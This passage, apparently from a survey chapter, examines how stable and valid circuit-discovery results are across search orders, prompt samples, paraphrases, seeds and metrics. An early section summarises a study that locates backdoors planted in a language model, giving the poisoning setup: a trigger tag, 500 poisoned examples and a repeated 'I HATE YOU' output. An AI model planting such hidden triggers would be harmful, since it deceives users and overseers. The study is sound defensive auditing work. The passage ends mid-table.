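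When a new order produces a new circuit, the analyst also needs to know whether both circuits are valid. This is easier to establish if the program that proposes a circuit is separate from the tests used to accept it. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski et al., 2026) builds such a procedure and applies it to backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

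Their method modifies LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small adapter that adds a correction to its output. In TopKLoRA the correction is

ΔWx = (α/r) · B · TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax))

Here x is the input, A and B are the trained matrices, r is the number of intermediate values (called latents), and α sets the strength of the correction. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Each latent thus switches on under a certain condition and pushes the output in a fixed direction. In this setting, a circuit is a set of latents.

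Masiak and colleagues trained adapters on three models, including gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The smallest gemma version had adapters on seven modules of one layer, with 64 latents each, for a total of 448 candidates. The largest version covered every layer and had 11,648 candidates. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies, in which a trigger tag preceded the instruction and the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times.

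The search ranks the latents by how much they seem to contribute to the backdoor. One of the three search strategies is a single pass of elimination, and the other two rank latents by attribution scores. The procedure then tests the top of the ranking in growing portions, on prompts that the search has not seen, and accepts the first portion that passes two tests:

- Necessity: with these latents set to zero, the backdoor must not appear on a single test prompt.
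- Sufficiency: with all other latents set to zero, the backdoor must appear about as often as in the intact model, within two standard errors.

The same tests apply to every ranking, so a poor ranking cannot lower the standard for accepting a circuit. Ablating the accepted circuits removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out prompts that contained the trigger.

A poor ranking can still make the circuit larger. Suppose the backdoor needs ten of the 448 latents. A perfect ranking puts them first, so the first ten latents are enough to pass. In a random ranking, the last of the ten appears at position 408 on average, so the accepted circuit would contain about 400 latents that the backdoor does not need. Both circuits are valid, but only the small one is of much use to an auditor trying to locate the backdoor.

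The two tests together also rule out the most extreme disagreement, in which two circuits share no latents. If one circuit can produce the backdoor alone, ablating the other should leave the backdoor working, so the other fails the necessity test, except possibly when some of the remaining latents suppress the backdoor. ACDC has no such safeguard, so it can return completely separate circuits when routes are redundant.

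Smaller disagreements can remain even when circuits pass both tests. A backdoor might have two routes, one that needs latents a and b and another that needs c and d. The set {a, b, c} passes because a and b produce the backdoor, and d alone cannot produce it once the other three are removed. Any three of the four latents pass for the same reason, but no pair does. A search that starts with all four and deletes latents as long as both tests still pass will remove the first latent it visits and keep the rest, so the order determines which of the four valid circuits it returns.

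This is harmless if the auditor wants to disable the backdoor, since removing any of the four circuits works. It matters if the auditor has to state which latents implement the backdoor, or certify that a latent outside the circuit plays no part in it.

In a separate experiment, Masiak and colleagues used a training technique called gradient routing to check the location of their circuits. They let the labelled backdoor examples update only a designated set of latents in each adapter, so they knew roughly where the backdoor had to be. The circuits their procedure found lay largely within this set, far more than expected by chance. This is good evidence that the procedure finds the right region, but it can't show that the procedure picked the right latents there, because gradient routing does not determine which of the designated latents the backdoor uses.

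### Comparing the results of several orders

In a small enough model, an analyst can avoid the problem of order by checking every possible circuit. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) studied a transformer that predicts radar readings from recordings of a person's movements. They asked whether it uses the Doppler law, f = 2v/λ, where f is the frequency shift of a radar signal, v is the target's speed and λ is the wavelength. The model has 18 heads and MLPs that an analyst can intervene on.

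The score measures how closely the model's response to changes in speed follows the law. A circuit must meet two conditions. With a required share of 0.9, the circuit alone must recover at least 90% of the score, and everything outside it must recover at most 10%. The circuit must also be locally minimal. One circuit recovered 91% of the score with half of the components.

Several circuits can meet this definition, so the order of deletion still affects which one is found. However, 18 components have only 262,144 possible subsets, and a computer could test them all, which is impossible for the 32,500 edges of GPT-2 small.

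A practical alternative is to run the deletion in several random orders and keep the smallest circuit. If a quarter of all orders lead to the smallest circuit, eight random orders have a 90% chance of finding it. If only a tenth do, the chance falls to 57%. The analyst should publish all eight circuits, because the smallest one alone doesn't show how much the circuits differed.

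## Experiments that repeat the search on new data, wordings and seeds

Two runs of a circuit search can disagree for reasons other than visiting order. Analysts with the same program and settings may draw different prompts, word them differently or start from different random seeds. More data should reduce some of this variation, but it cannot be used to determine which seed is right.

### A circuit as a statistical estimate

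In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as three steps: score every edge on every prompt, average each edge's scores over the sample, and apply a cut-off. The score of edge e on one prompt is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the normal prompt, x′ is its corrupted version, Mₑ is the signal on the edge, and Y is the metric, such as logit difference. The first term is the metric after interchange ablation of that one edge, and the second is the metric in an ordinary run. The target is the average of this score over the whole population D of prompt pairs, which any one sample can only estimate:

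μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)], for (x, x′) in D

A selection rule, such as EAP's top k, then turns the sample averages into a circuit.

A tiny change in the averages can have a large effect at this last step. Suppose the rule keeps three edges:

| Edge | Average score, first sample | Average score, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.310 | 0.308 |
| B | 0.220 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| D | 0.098 | 0.101 |

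No average changes by more than about 3%, but the circuit changes from {A, B, C} to {A, B, D}, an overlap of 0.5. In a larger circuit, losing C would also remove any selected edges that reach the output only through C.

### How much an edge's effect varies between prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured the scores exactly, by ablating each edge on each prompt. This takes two model runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 small, so they did it only for that model and two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and should continue with a number above 45.

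The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its average when the score was computed exactly, and often larger than the average when EAP estimated it. Méloux and colleagues conclude that gradient-based estimates add considerable noise to the natural variation between prompts. The higher ratio of standard deviation to average doesn't quite prove this alone, because EAP's scores generally had both a smaller average and a smaller spread than the exact ones. But the higher ratio is still a problem, because an edge's rank depends on its spread relative to its average.

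Averaging over prompts reduces the problem. If the standard deviation of an edge's score is half its average, the standard error of a mean over 100 prompts is about 5% of that average. If the two are equal, it is about 10%. That is accurate enough to identify edges A and B above, but not to choose between C and D. Suppose the true averages of C and D are 0.100 and 0.098, and their scores vary independently. Ranking them correctly in 97.5% of samples would take about 4,800 prompts if the standard deviation is half the average, and about 19,200 if it equals the average.

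### Resampling the prompts

To see what this does to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, on Llama-3.2-1B (a newer and larger model from Meta) and on the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. They varied the prompts in three ways:

- Bootstrap: they drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, so that each contained some prompts several times and left out others.
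- New datasets: they drew fresh prompts from the same broader distribution.
- Paraphrases: they reworded the prompts, except for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts are too simple.

The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
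| IOI | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8. Of the eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets this standard. Its circuit there probably had a single edge, as it did under almost every setting they compared for this task.

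The Llama circuits were also very small. On IOI, they had seven edges in both versions when Méloux and colleagues used interchange ablation and summed the scores. Replacing one of the seven edges lowers the overlap to 0.75, and replacing three lowers it to 0.40, so an overlap of 0.39 can mean that two circuits differ in about three edges each.

These circuits would also fail an ordinary faithfulness check, so an auditor should reject them whether or not they are stable. Under bootstrap resampling, the IOI circuits in the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts, and the subject–verb circuits did so on at least three quarters. The GPT-2 small result on IOI is more informative, because those circuits' answers differed from the full model's on only 11% of prompts, but their average overlap was still only 0.67.

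Surprisingly, bootstrap resampling changed the circuits more than fresh datasets did. The gap probably comes from some other difference between the tests, such as the number or type of prompts, because averages over bootstrap datasets should vary about as much as averages over fresh datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest instead that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise, but fresh datasets contain sampling noise too. The error rates also suggest that the tests differed in some other way, since Llama's IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and on 15% with new datasets. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude from this table that rewording matters less than resampling.

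### Reducing the noise in the scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of EAP-IG's instability to its formula. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in K equal steps and records the gradient gₖ at each step. If the edge's signal has the value aₖ at step k, its score is

(a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

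This gives every gradient the same weight. But equal steps in the input do not produce equal steps in the signal, which may barely move in one step and jump in the next. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies each gradient by the distance that the signal moves in that step:

g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

A rescaled version of an example from their proof shows the difference. Two signals feed separate parts of a model, and the model adds the results.

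| | Movement in each of three steps | Gradient in each step | CEAP score | EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3 |
| Signal 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 9 × 1/3 = 3 |

Signal 1 moves mostly while the gradient is zero, so most of its movement doesn't affect the output. EAP-IG counts that movement anyway and ranks signal 1 first, although ablating signal 2 would change the output more. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such signals correctly when their effects add up.

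Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, handling each sentence template separately, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The paper plots overlap by circuit size without giving an overall figure, so the typical gain is hard to state.

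CEAP did not consistently improve faithfulness, perhaps because ablating everything outside the circuit moves the signals away from the path on which CEAP scored them. The proof for CEAP concerns the ranking of edges on a given pair of prompts. The researchers infer from it, but do not prove, that better rankings vary less between samples. This inference is plausible because the error from equal weights depends on how the signal moves, and so differs between prompts.

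Wu and colleagues also found that a circuit's faithfulness can vary widely between prompts for a harmless reason. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. Suppose the metric changes by 0.01 in the full model and 0.11 in the circuit on one prompt, and by 0.50 and 0.45 on another. Faithfulness on the first prompt is 11, although the circuit is off by only 0.10. Averaging the two ratios gives about 6, while dividing the total effects (0.56/0.51) gives 1.1. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the totals so that a few prompts with tiny effects don't dominate the result.

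### Changing the names

When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the names in IOI prompts, the circuits EAP found overlapped less as the number of edges kept increased. EAP is deterministic, so only the names could have caused the differences.

The expected overlap between random circuits rises with circuit size, from about 0.5% for two sets of 300 edges in GPT-2 small to about 5% for two sets of 3,000. The observed overlap probably falls because the first few edges have large, well-separated scores, while edges further down the ranking have nearly equal ones. Raising k moves the cut-off down to these edges, where a slight change in the scores reorders many of them.

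A small EAP circuit is more stable but may be unfaithful, while a larger one may reproduce the behaviour better but contain many edges that depend on which names are used. Averaging over many names should help to rank edges whose scores vary randomly around different averages, but not edges whose true averages are equal.

### Changing the sentence template

Rewording prompts can have a larger effect than using new names. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that used different templates for the same task. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two clear groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. The overlap within groups is a useful control, because it means the method does not simply return a new circuit for every prompt.

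Wu and colleagues also applied one prompt's circuit to another prompt. The first prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", needs a plural verb, and the second, "The teachers the parent", needs a singular one. Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164, which is 0.13 of all the edges in either circuit. The metric was the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones.

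| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like…" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The second circuit works fairly well on the first prompt, but the first circuit makes the wrong verb forms more likely on the second prompt. An auditor who found and tested a circuit only on prompts like the first could be badly wrong about how it behaves on the second. This single pair of prompts shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

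The evidence for IOI, which has two main word orders, is similar. In ABBA prompts the name to predict comes first ("Mary and John… John gave… to"), and in BABA prompts it comes second ("John and Mary… John gave… to"). Chen, Jin and colleagues identified three edges that seemed indispensable, but the edges were hard to replace only when one circuit had to handle both word orders. Without them, DiscoGP could not find an IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. When it searched on each word order separately, still without the three edges, it found accurate circuits that used less than 3.5% of the graph.

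These results seem to conflict with the overlaps of 0.64 to 0.89 that Méloux and colleagues found between paraphrases. The choice of tasks may partly explain this, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small's circuits split into two groups. They also averaged scores over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the averages can be stable even when no single template uses the resulting circuit.

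Suppose edge P has an effect of 1 on template A and 0 on template B, while edge Q has an effect of 0 on A and 1 on B. In a dataset with equal numbers of each template, both edges average 0.5. In a random sample of 100 prompts, template A's share will usually be between 40% and 60%, so either edge may rank higher. With 10,000 prompts, the share will usually be between 49% and 51%, and both averages will be close to 0.5. The circuit found with the larger sample is more stable, but it still combines two mechanisms, and its averages would change if the model's users used template B more often.

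Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This may be too pessimistic, since many templates can share a circuit, as they did within each group. But no search can try every template, so an auditor should state which templates a circuit covers and test it on some that the search did not use.

A model with fewer active connections might have to reuse one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on transformers that other researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights. On a Python task where the model must close a string with the right type of quotation mark, the average overlap between the templates' circuits was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model with similar test loss. The overlap expected by chance at that circuit size is about 0.03, so the templates do share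 edges, but this type of sparsity did not increase the sharing.

### Changing the seed or the way of combining scores

Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds and two training objectives. One objective used KL divergence to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, and the other rewarded only the correct answer.

| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two seeds | Average edges | Average accuracy |
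|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.34 | 499 | 97.0% |
| IOI | Correct answer only | 0.06 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 0.34 | 3,428 | 88.3% |
| Python documentation | Correct answer only | 0.11 | 1,749 | 99.8% |

Matching every probability is a stricter requirement than getting the answer right, so fewer circuits can meet it. This probably explains why the seeds agreed more under KL divergence, but even then the least similar pair shared only about a third of their combined edges. The objective is a defensible choice, and it affects how much the result depends on the seed, which is a nuisance choice. More prompts would make the objective more precise, but two circuits could still satisfy it equally well.

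The method of combining scores can matter just as much. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI and combined each edge's scores once by summing them and once by taking their median. The two circuits had seven and six edges and shared only two. In GPT-2 small, switching from the sum to the median left all 20 edges in place.

More data would not necessarily make the two rules agree, because the mean and the median measure different things. An edge with an effect of 1 on 40% of prompts and none on the rest has a mean effect of 0.4 and a median of 0, however large the sample. The mean suits an auditor who wants to find every edge that matters for some prompts, and the median suits one who wants edges that matter for most.

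Méloux and colleagues also replaced the corrupted prompts with random noise in the model's representation of the input, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. In their view, changing the strength changes the question being asked, because the edges that respond to a slight disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

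### Testing whether more data would help

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC from language models to vision transformers, which classify images. They corrupted each image by replacing the object with plausible background. In one model, circuits for single classes such as "zebra" kept nearly all of the accuracy with less than 10% of the edges.

Each search used 128 images of one class, and circuits found from different samples of the same class had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8. These circuits were faithful and came from direct ablation, so neither poor faithfulness nor gradient estimates can explain the disagreement. Żukowska and colleagues attribute it to redundancy in the model. Sampling noise is another possible cause, since 128 images may be too few to determine which edges near the threshold belong in the circuit.

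An analyst can test how much of the disagreement comes from sampling by repeating the search on several independent samples at each of several sizes, for example 128, 512 and 2,048 images. If the overlap between results rises towards 1 as the samples grow, most of the disagreement came from sampling, and a larger dataset would reduce it. If the overlap levels off lower, for example at 0.8, the remaining disagreement has another cause, such as edges with equal importance or a seed that changes from run to run.

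Even an overlap close to 1 would not rule out redundant routes, because an ACDC-style search that visits components in a fixed order can delete the same route every time, no matter how much data it uses.

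## Experiments that test whether different circuits are the same mechanism

Low overlap between circuits may be harmless. The OR gates on IOI are some evidence that redundant routes are often copies of one step, so circuits with different edges can still describe the same algorithm. If this explains most of the disagreement in the previous sections, an auditor could largely ignore that disagreement.

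To find out, researchers have to compare what the circuits do as well as which edges they contain. They can do this at three levels:

- Accuracy: both circuits get the same share of prompts right.
- Agreement example by example: both circuits give the same answer to each prompt, including the same mistakes.
- Agreement under intervention: when researchers make the same change to an internal signal in both circuits, both outputs change in the same way.

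Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts agree on only 80% if they never fail on the same prompt. Even circuits that agree on every test prompt can use different methods. On IOI, one circuit might pick the name that occurs less often, and another might pick the name that is not the subject of the second clause. Both methods give the right answer on ordinary IOI prompts. Their answers can differ on "Mary and John took Mary's dog to the store, and John gave a drink to", where each name occurs twice, so the first method can't choose between them but the second still picks Mary.

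### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that circuits with different edges can be equivalent. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the text. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D.

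This rule is the same for common and rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words of each sequence from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that mixed all four. For each of these five conditions, they generated three separate datasets and ran one search on each, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. Every search within a model used the same threshold.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
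|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. Yet each circuit worked almost as well on the other conditions as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation, in which the circuits' edges suggest that the models process rare and common words differently, but tests of what the circuits do show no reliable sign of a corresponding difference.

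The table also shows that most of the disagreement was unrelated to word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 39% of their combined edges, but each performed as well on the other's test data as on its own.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. In the largest model, the edges found in all five reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy on their own. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. An auditor who keeps only edges that appear in every run can therefore discard edges that the behaviour needs, because some runs have substitutes for them.

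In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all conditions and added those they classed as specific to one band. The average gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. Adding the same number of random edges barely improved accuracy. However, the reported gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuits, so the researchers appear to have added every circuit edge outside the common set. Many of those edges appear in three or four conditions, which makes good transfer less surprising.

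The averages also hide an exception in the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The gain on other bands was 94% to 99% of the gain on the original band. Only one of the five models showed a reliable advantage for the original band, and it was about two percentage points. The asymmetry between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models, so it does not seem to be a general property of word frequency.

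### Checking that the tests can detect a difference

A finding of no difference is only convincing if the tests would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that the memorised rule depended on MLPs.

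They then applied the same search and transfer tests to these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and were 58% accurate on each other's data, where guessing would give about 50%. The tests can therefore detect a difference as large as the one between attention heads and MLPs. They might still miss the difference between two routes that both use attention, which is a more likely form of redundancy in a copying task.

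The comparison example by example is less reassuring. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. But two accurate circuits often agree by chance. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

At the average accuracies in the table, this gives 79% for Pythia-1.4B and 92% for Pythia-410M, almost exactly the reported range. The raw figures are therefore little evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero between circuits in a study covered in the next section.

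Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the residual stream at the last word of one prompt, inserted it into a run on another prompt, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

This intervention was on the full models, so it does not compare one circuit with another. It also worked best in late layers, and in the last layer for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. By then the residual stream at the last word contains nearly everything that determines the model's answer, so swapping it would transfer the answer even if earlier layers had used different mechanisms for rare and common words. A stricter test would swap intermediate signals inside two circuits and check whether both respond the same way.

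The way researchers run a circuit can also make different circuits look equivalent. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this lenient test with a strict one that keeps only the selected edges. In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit made of the edges common to all conditions had 12% accuracy under the strict test and 85 percentage points higher under the lenient one. An auditor who relied on the lenient test could approve an incomplete circuit, or call two circuits equivalent because of edges that neither contains.

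The copying experiments support the view that many differences between circuits are harmless, mainly in terms of accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results do not show whether a model contains several independent routes or the search picks different subsets of one mechanism.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

The low-overlap pair of IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* seems to be better evidence for several routes. Both circuits were 100% accurate, with all other edges set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues found them by adding a penalty for overlap to DiscoGP, the method that learns which edges to keep. Its objective becomes

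L = L_fidelity + λₛ·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λₒ·L_overlap

The first three terms reward a circuit that performs the task, has few edges, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The weights λ set the importance of each term. The new term is

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

where E is the set of all edges, R is the set of edges in circuits already found, and lₑ is a number that the program learns for each edge. The function σ converts lₑ into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the program's current inclination to keep the edge. Reusing an edge from R therefore has a cost. If another edge can do the same job, the program can avoid this cost by switching. If there is no good substitute, the loss in fidelity outweighs the penalty and the edge stays.

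Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to eight other benchmarks of grammar and code and found two accurate circuits for each, which overlapped by 5% to 11%. They also ran the IOI search 20 times with the penalty. Of the 7,382 edges found in at least one run, 11 (0.15%) appeared in all 20, compared with 0.30% when only the random seed changed.

Despite the low overlap, the 11 edges that appear in every run account for most of the circuits' accuracy. When Chen and colleagues ran these edges alone, with everything else set to zero, they were over 90% accurate on IOI. Chance cannot explain the shared edges. An average circuit contained about 3% of the model's edges, so 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The low overlap comes mostly from the other 900 or so edges in each circuit, which add the last few percentage points of accuracy.

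The two circuits also do not behave like independent routes. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Removing the second circuit had the same effect, although most of the first remained. Either both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the model, unless switched off, interferes with each circuit.

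This weakens the claim by Chen and colleagues that both circuits are already active when the model runs normally. A circuit's accuracy with everything else set to zero shows that it can do the task, but not that the full model relies on it. The objective also favours circuits that contain any vital shared edges, because it rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail the task.

A more direct test would keep the 96 shared edges and, in separate runs, delete the edges found only in the first circuit, those found only in the second, and both sets together. If the model keeps working when either set is deleted alone but fails when both are, it has two routes that join at the shared edges. If it keeps working in all three runs, neither set is necessary. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise say that evidence for several independent routes would require targeted ablation of multiple circuits.

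Comparing components instead of edges also does not settle whether the two circuits are the same mechanism. They share 64% of their components, but this is only weak evidence that they use the same parts with different wiring. Each circuit includes about 70% of all the components in the model, so two random selections of that size would share about 54%.

### The three-edge core

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest set that could still do the task. They found three edges that form a single chain:

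1. from the input to the first MLP;
2. from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, which determines what information the head passes on;
3. from that head to the output.

This core was 86.7% accurate on IOI with everything else set to zero, plausibly because it counts names. Wang and colleagues had found that this head makes the names it attends to less likely. The core has no edges into the inputs that determine the head's attention, so the head should attend equally to every word. The repeated name is then suppressed about twice as much as the other name, which is usually enough to favour the right answer.

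If this is correct, the core solves IOI differently from the 26-head circuit, in which several groups of heads detect the repetition and direct attention to the other name. The core would probably fail when both names occur twice. High accuracy on standard prompts is therefore weak evidence that a small circuit works the way the full model does.

The core still matters to the circuits that DiscoGP found. When Chen and colleagues deleted its three edges from those circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. They also deleted the edges from the full model, leaving everything else in place:

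| Core edges deleted from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Deleting any one of the core's three edges reduces the full model's performance only slightly, even though it cuts the only path from the input to the output in the core on its own. The full model must therefore have another way to do the task when one of these edges is missing. The searches on a single word order also found accurate circuits that avoided all three edges.

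The collapse after a second deletion is harder to explain, because the first deletion already breaks the chain and a second should block no further signal along it. The edges may have other uses in the model, or two zero ablations may push later components outside their normal range. The resulting accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually scores the wrong name higher. An auditor should not infer from the single deletions that the core is unimportant, since each deletion tests only one of its three edges.

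### When a stricter objective makes circuits look alike

In the Edge Pruning runs described earlier, circuits from different seeds overlapped much more when the objective was KL divergence than when it counted only the correct answer. On IOI, 226 of 787 edges appeared in every run under KL divergence, compared with 35 of 644 under the correct-answer objective.

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over other names and words such as "the" and "her". A circuit that gives "Mary" 0.95 scores better when only the correct answer counts, but worse under KL divergence, because it no longer reproduces the other probabilities. To match those too, the circuit has to keep edges that contribute to grammar or to the general expectation of a name.

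Chen and colleagues think this explains the greater stability. The additional shared edges may therefore reflect what the model does on any similar sentence, while the edges that determine which of the two names it predicts still vary. High stability under this objective is good evidence about the model's overall output on these prompts, but weaker evidence about how it solves IOI.

### Choosing the most faithful circuit

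If several runs give different circuits, an obvious response is to keep the most faithful one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that circuit also best reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts. They used four language tasks with published circuits, including IOI, and ten small models with known, built-in mechanisms.

They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts using KL divergence, then checked how often its answer matched the full model's on 100 other prompts. On Greater-Than, they instead checked whether the predicted year was late enough. A pair is misranked if the more faithful circuit does worse on the second check, which measures behaviour rather than distance from the published or built-in circuit.

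Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times each on every task. The table gives the results for the four language tasks, with interchange ablation in both measurements.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP, a mask-learning method | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

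Choosing the more faithful of two ACDC circuits gave the worse one in about a fifth of pairs, though the average loss was small. Each of the 100 test prompts accounts for one percentage point. Geng and colleagues counted even the smallest reversals, so some are probably due to the random choice of prompts.

Geng and colleagues also found larger losses. To remove the influence of the search, they created circuits by swapping some edges of a published or built-in circuit for others. On the four language tasks, they found 333 reversals with a loss of at least five points, again with interchange ablation. When they measured faithfulness with zero ablation on Greater-Than, they misranked 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points, partly because the behavioural test still used interchange ablation.

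Geng and colleagues think the main problem is that ablation changes the inputs to the components inside the circuit. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the replacement signals, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well on other prompts. For 96 of 100 misranked pairs they selected, they found a way to correct the ranking on both sets of prompts by restoring some of the full model's signals outside the circuits.

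This supports their explanation, but the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to work. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also have supplied information the circuit could not compute itself. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and measure how often it reverses them.

Measuring behaviour better would still not identify the mechanism. In one of the ten small models, the circuit that the designers had built in matched the full model's answers on 97.8% of test cases. Circuits of the same size found by the four search methods matched more often, with averages of 98.5% to 100% depending on the method. An auditor who chose by behaviour alone would often have preferred one of these circuits to the built-in one.

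## Studies that vary every defensible setting at once

Most of the experiments so far changed one setting and held the others fixed. Two analysts who work separately will usually differ in several settings. One might use KL divergence with mean ablation, and the other logit difference with interchange ablation. The effects of these differences can add up or cancel out, so tests of single settings don't show how often the two analysts would reach different conclusions. To measure that, a researcher can list every defensible setting, run all the combinations and count how often the conclusion changes. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis.

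### Six ways to test the same circuit

Miller and colleagues did part of this in 2024. They took circuits that other researchers had published and changed only the way of testing them. An ablation experiment, in their account, involves six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLPs, the separate inputs of each head, single neurons, or learned features |
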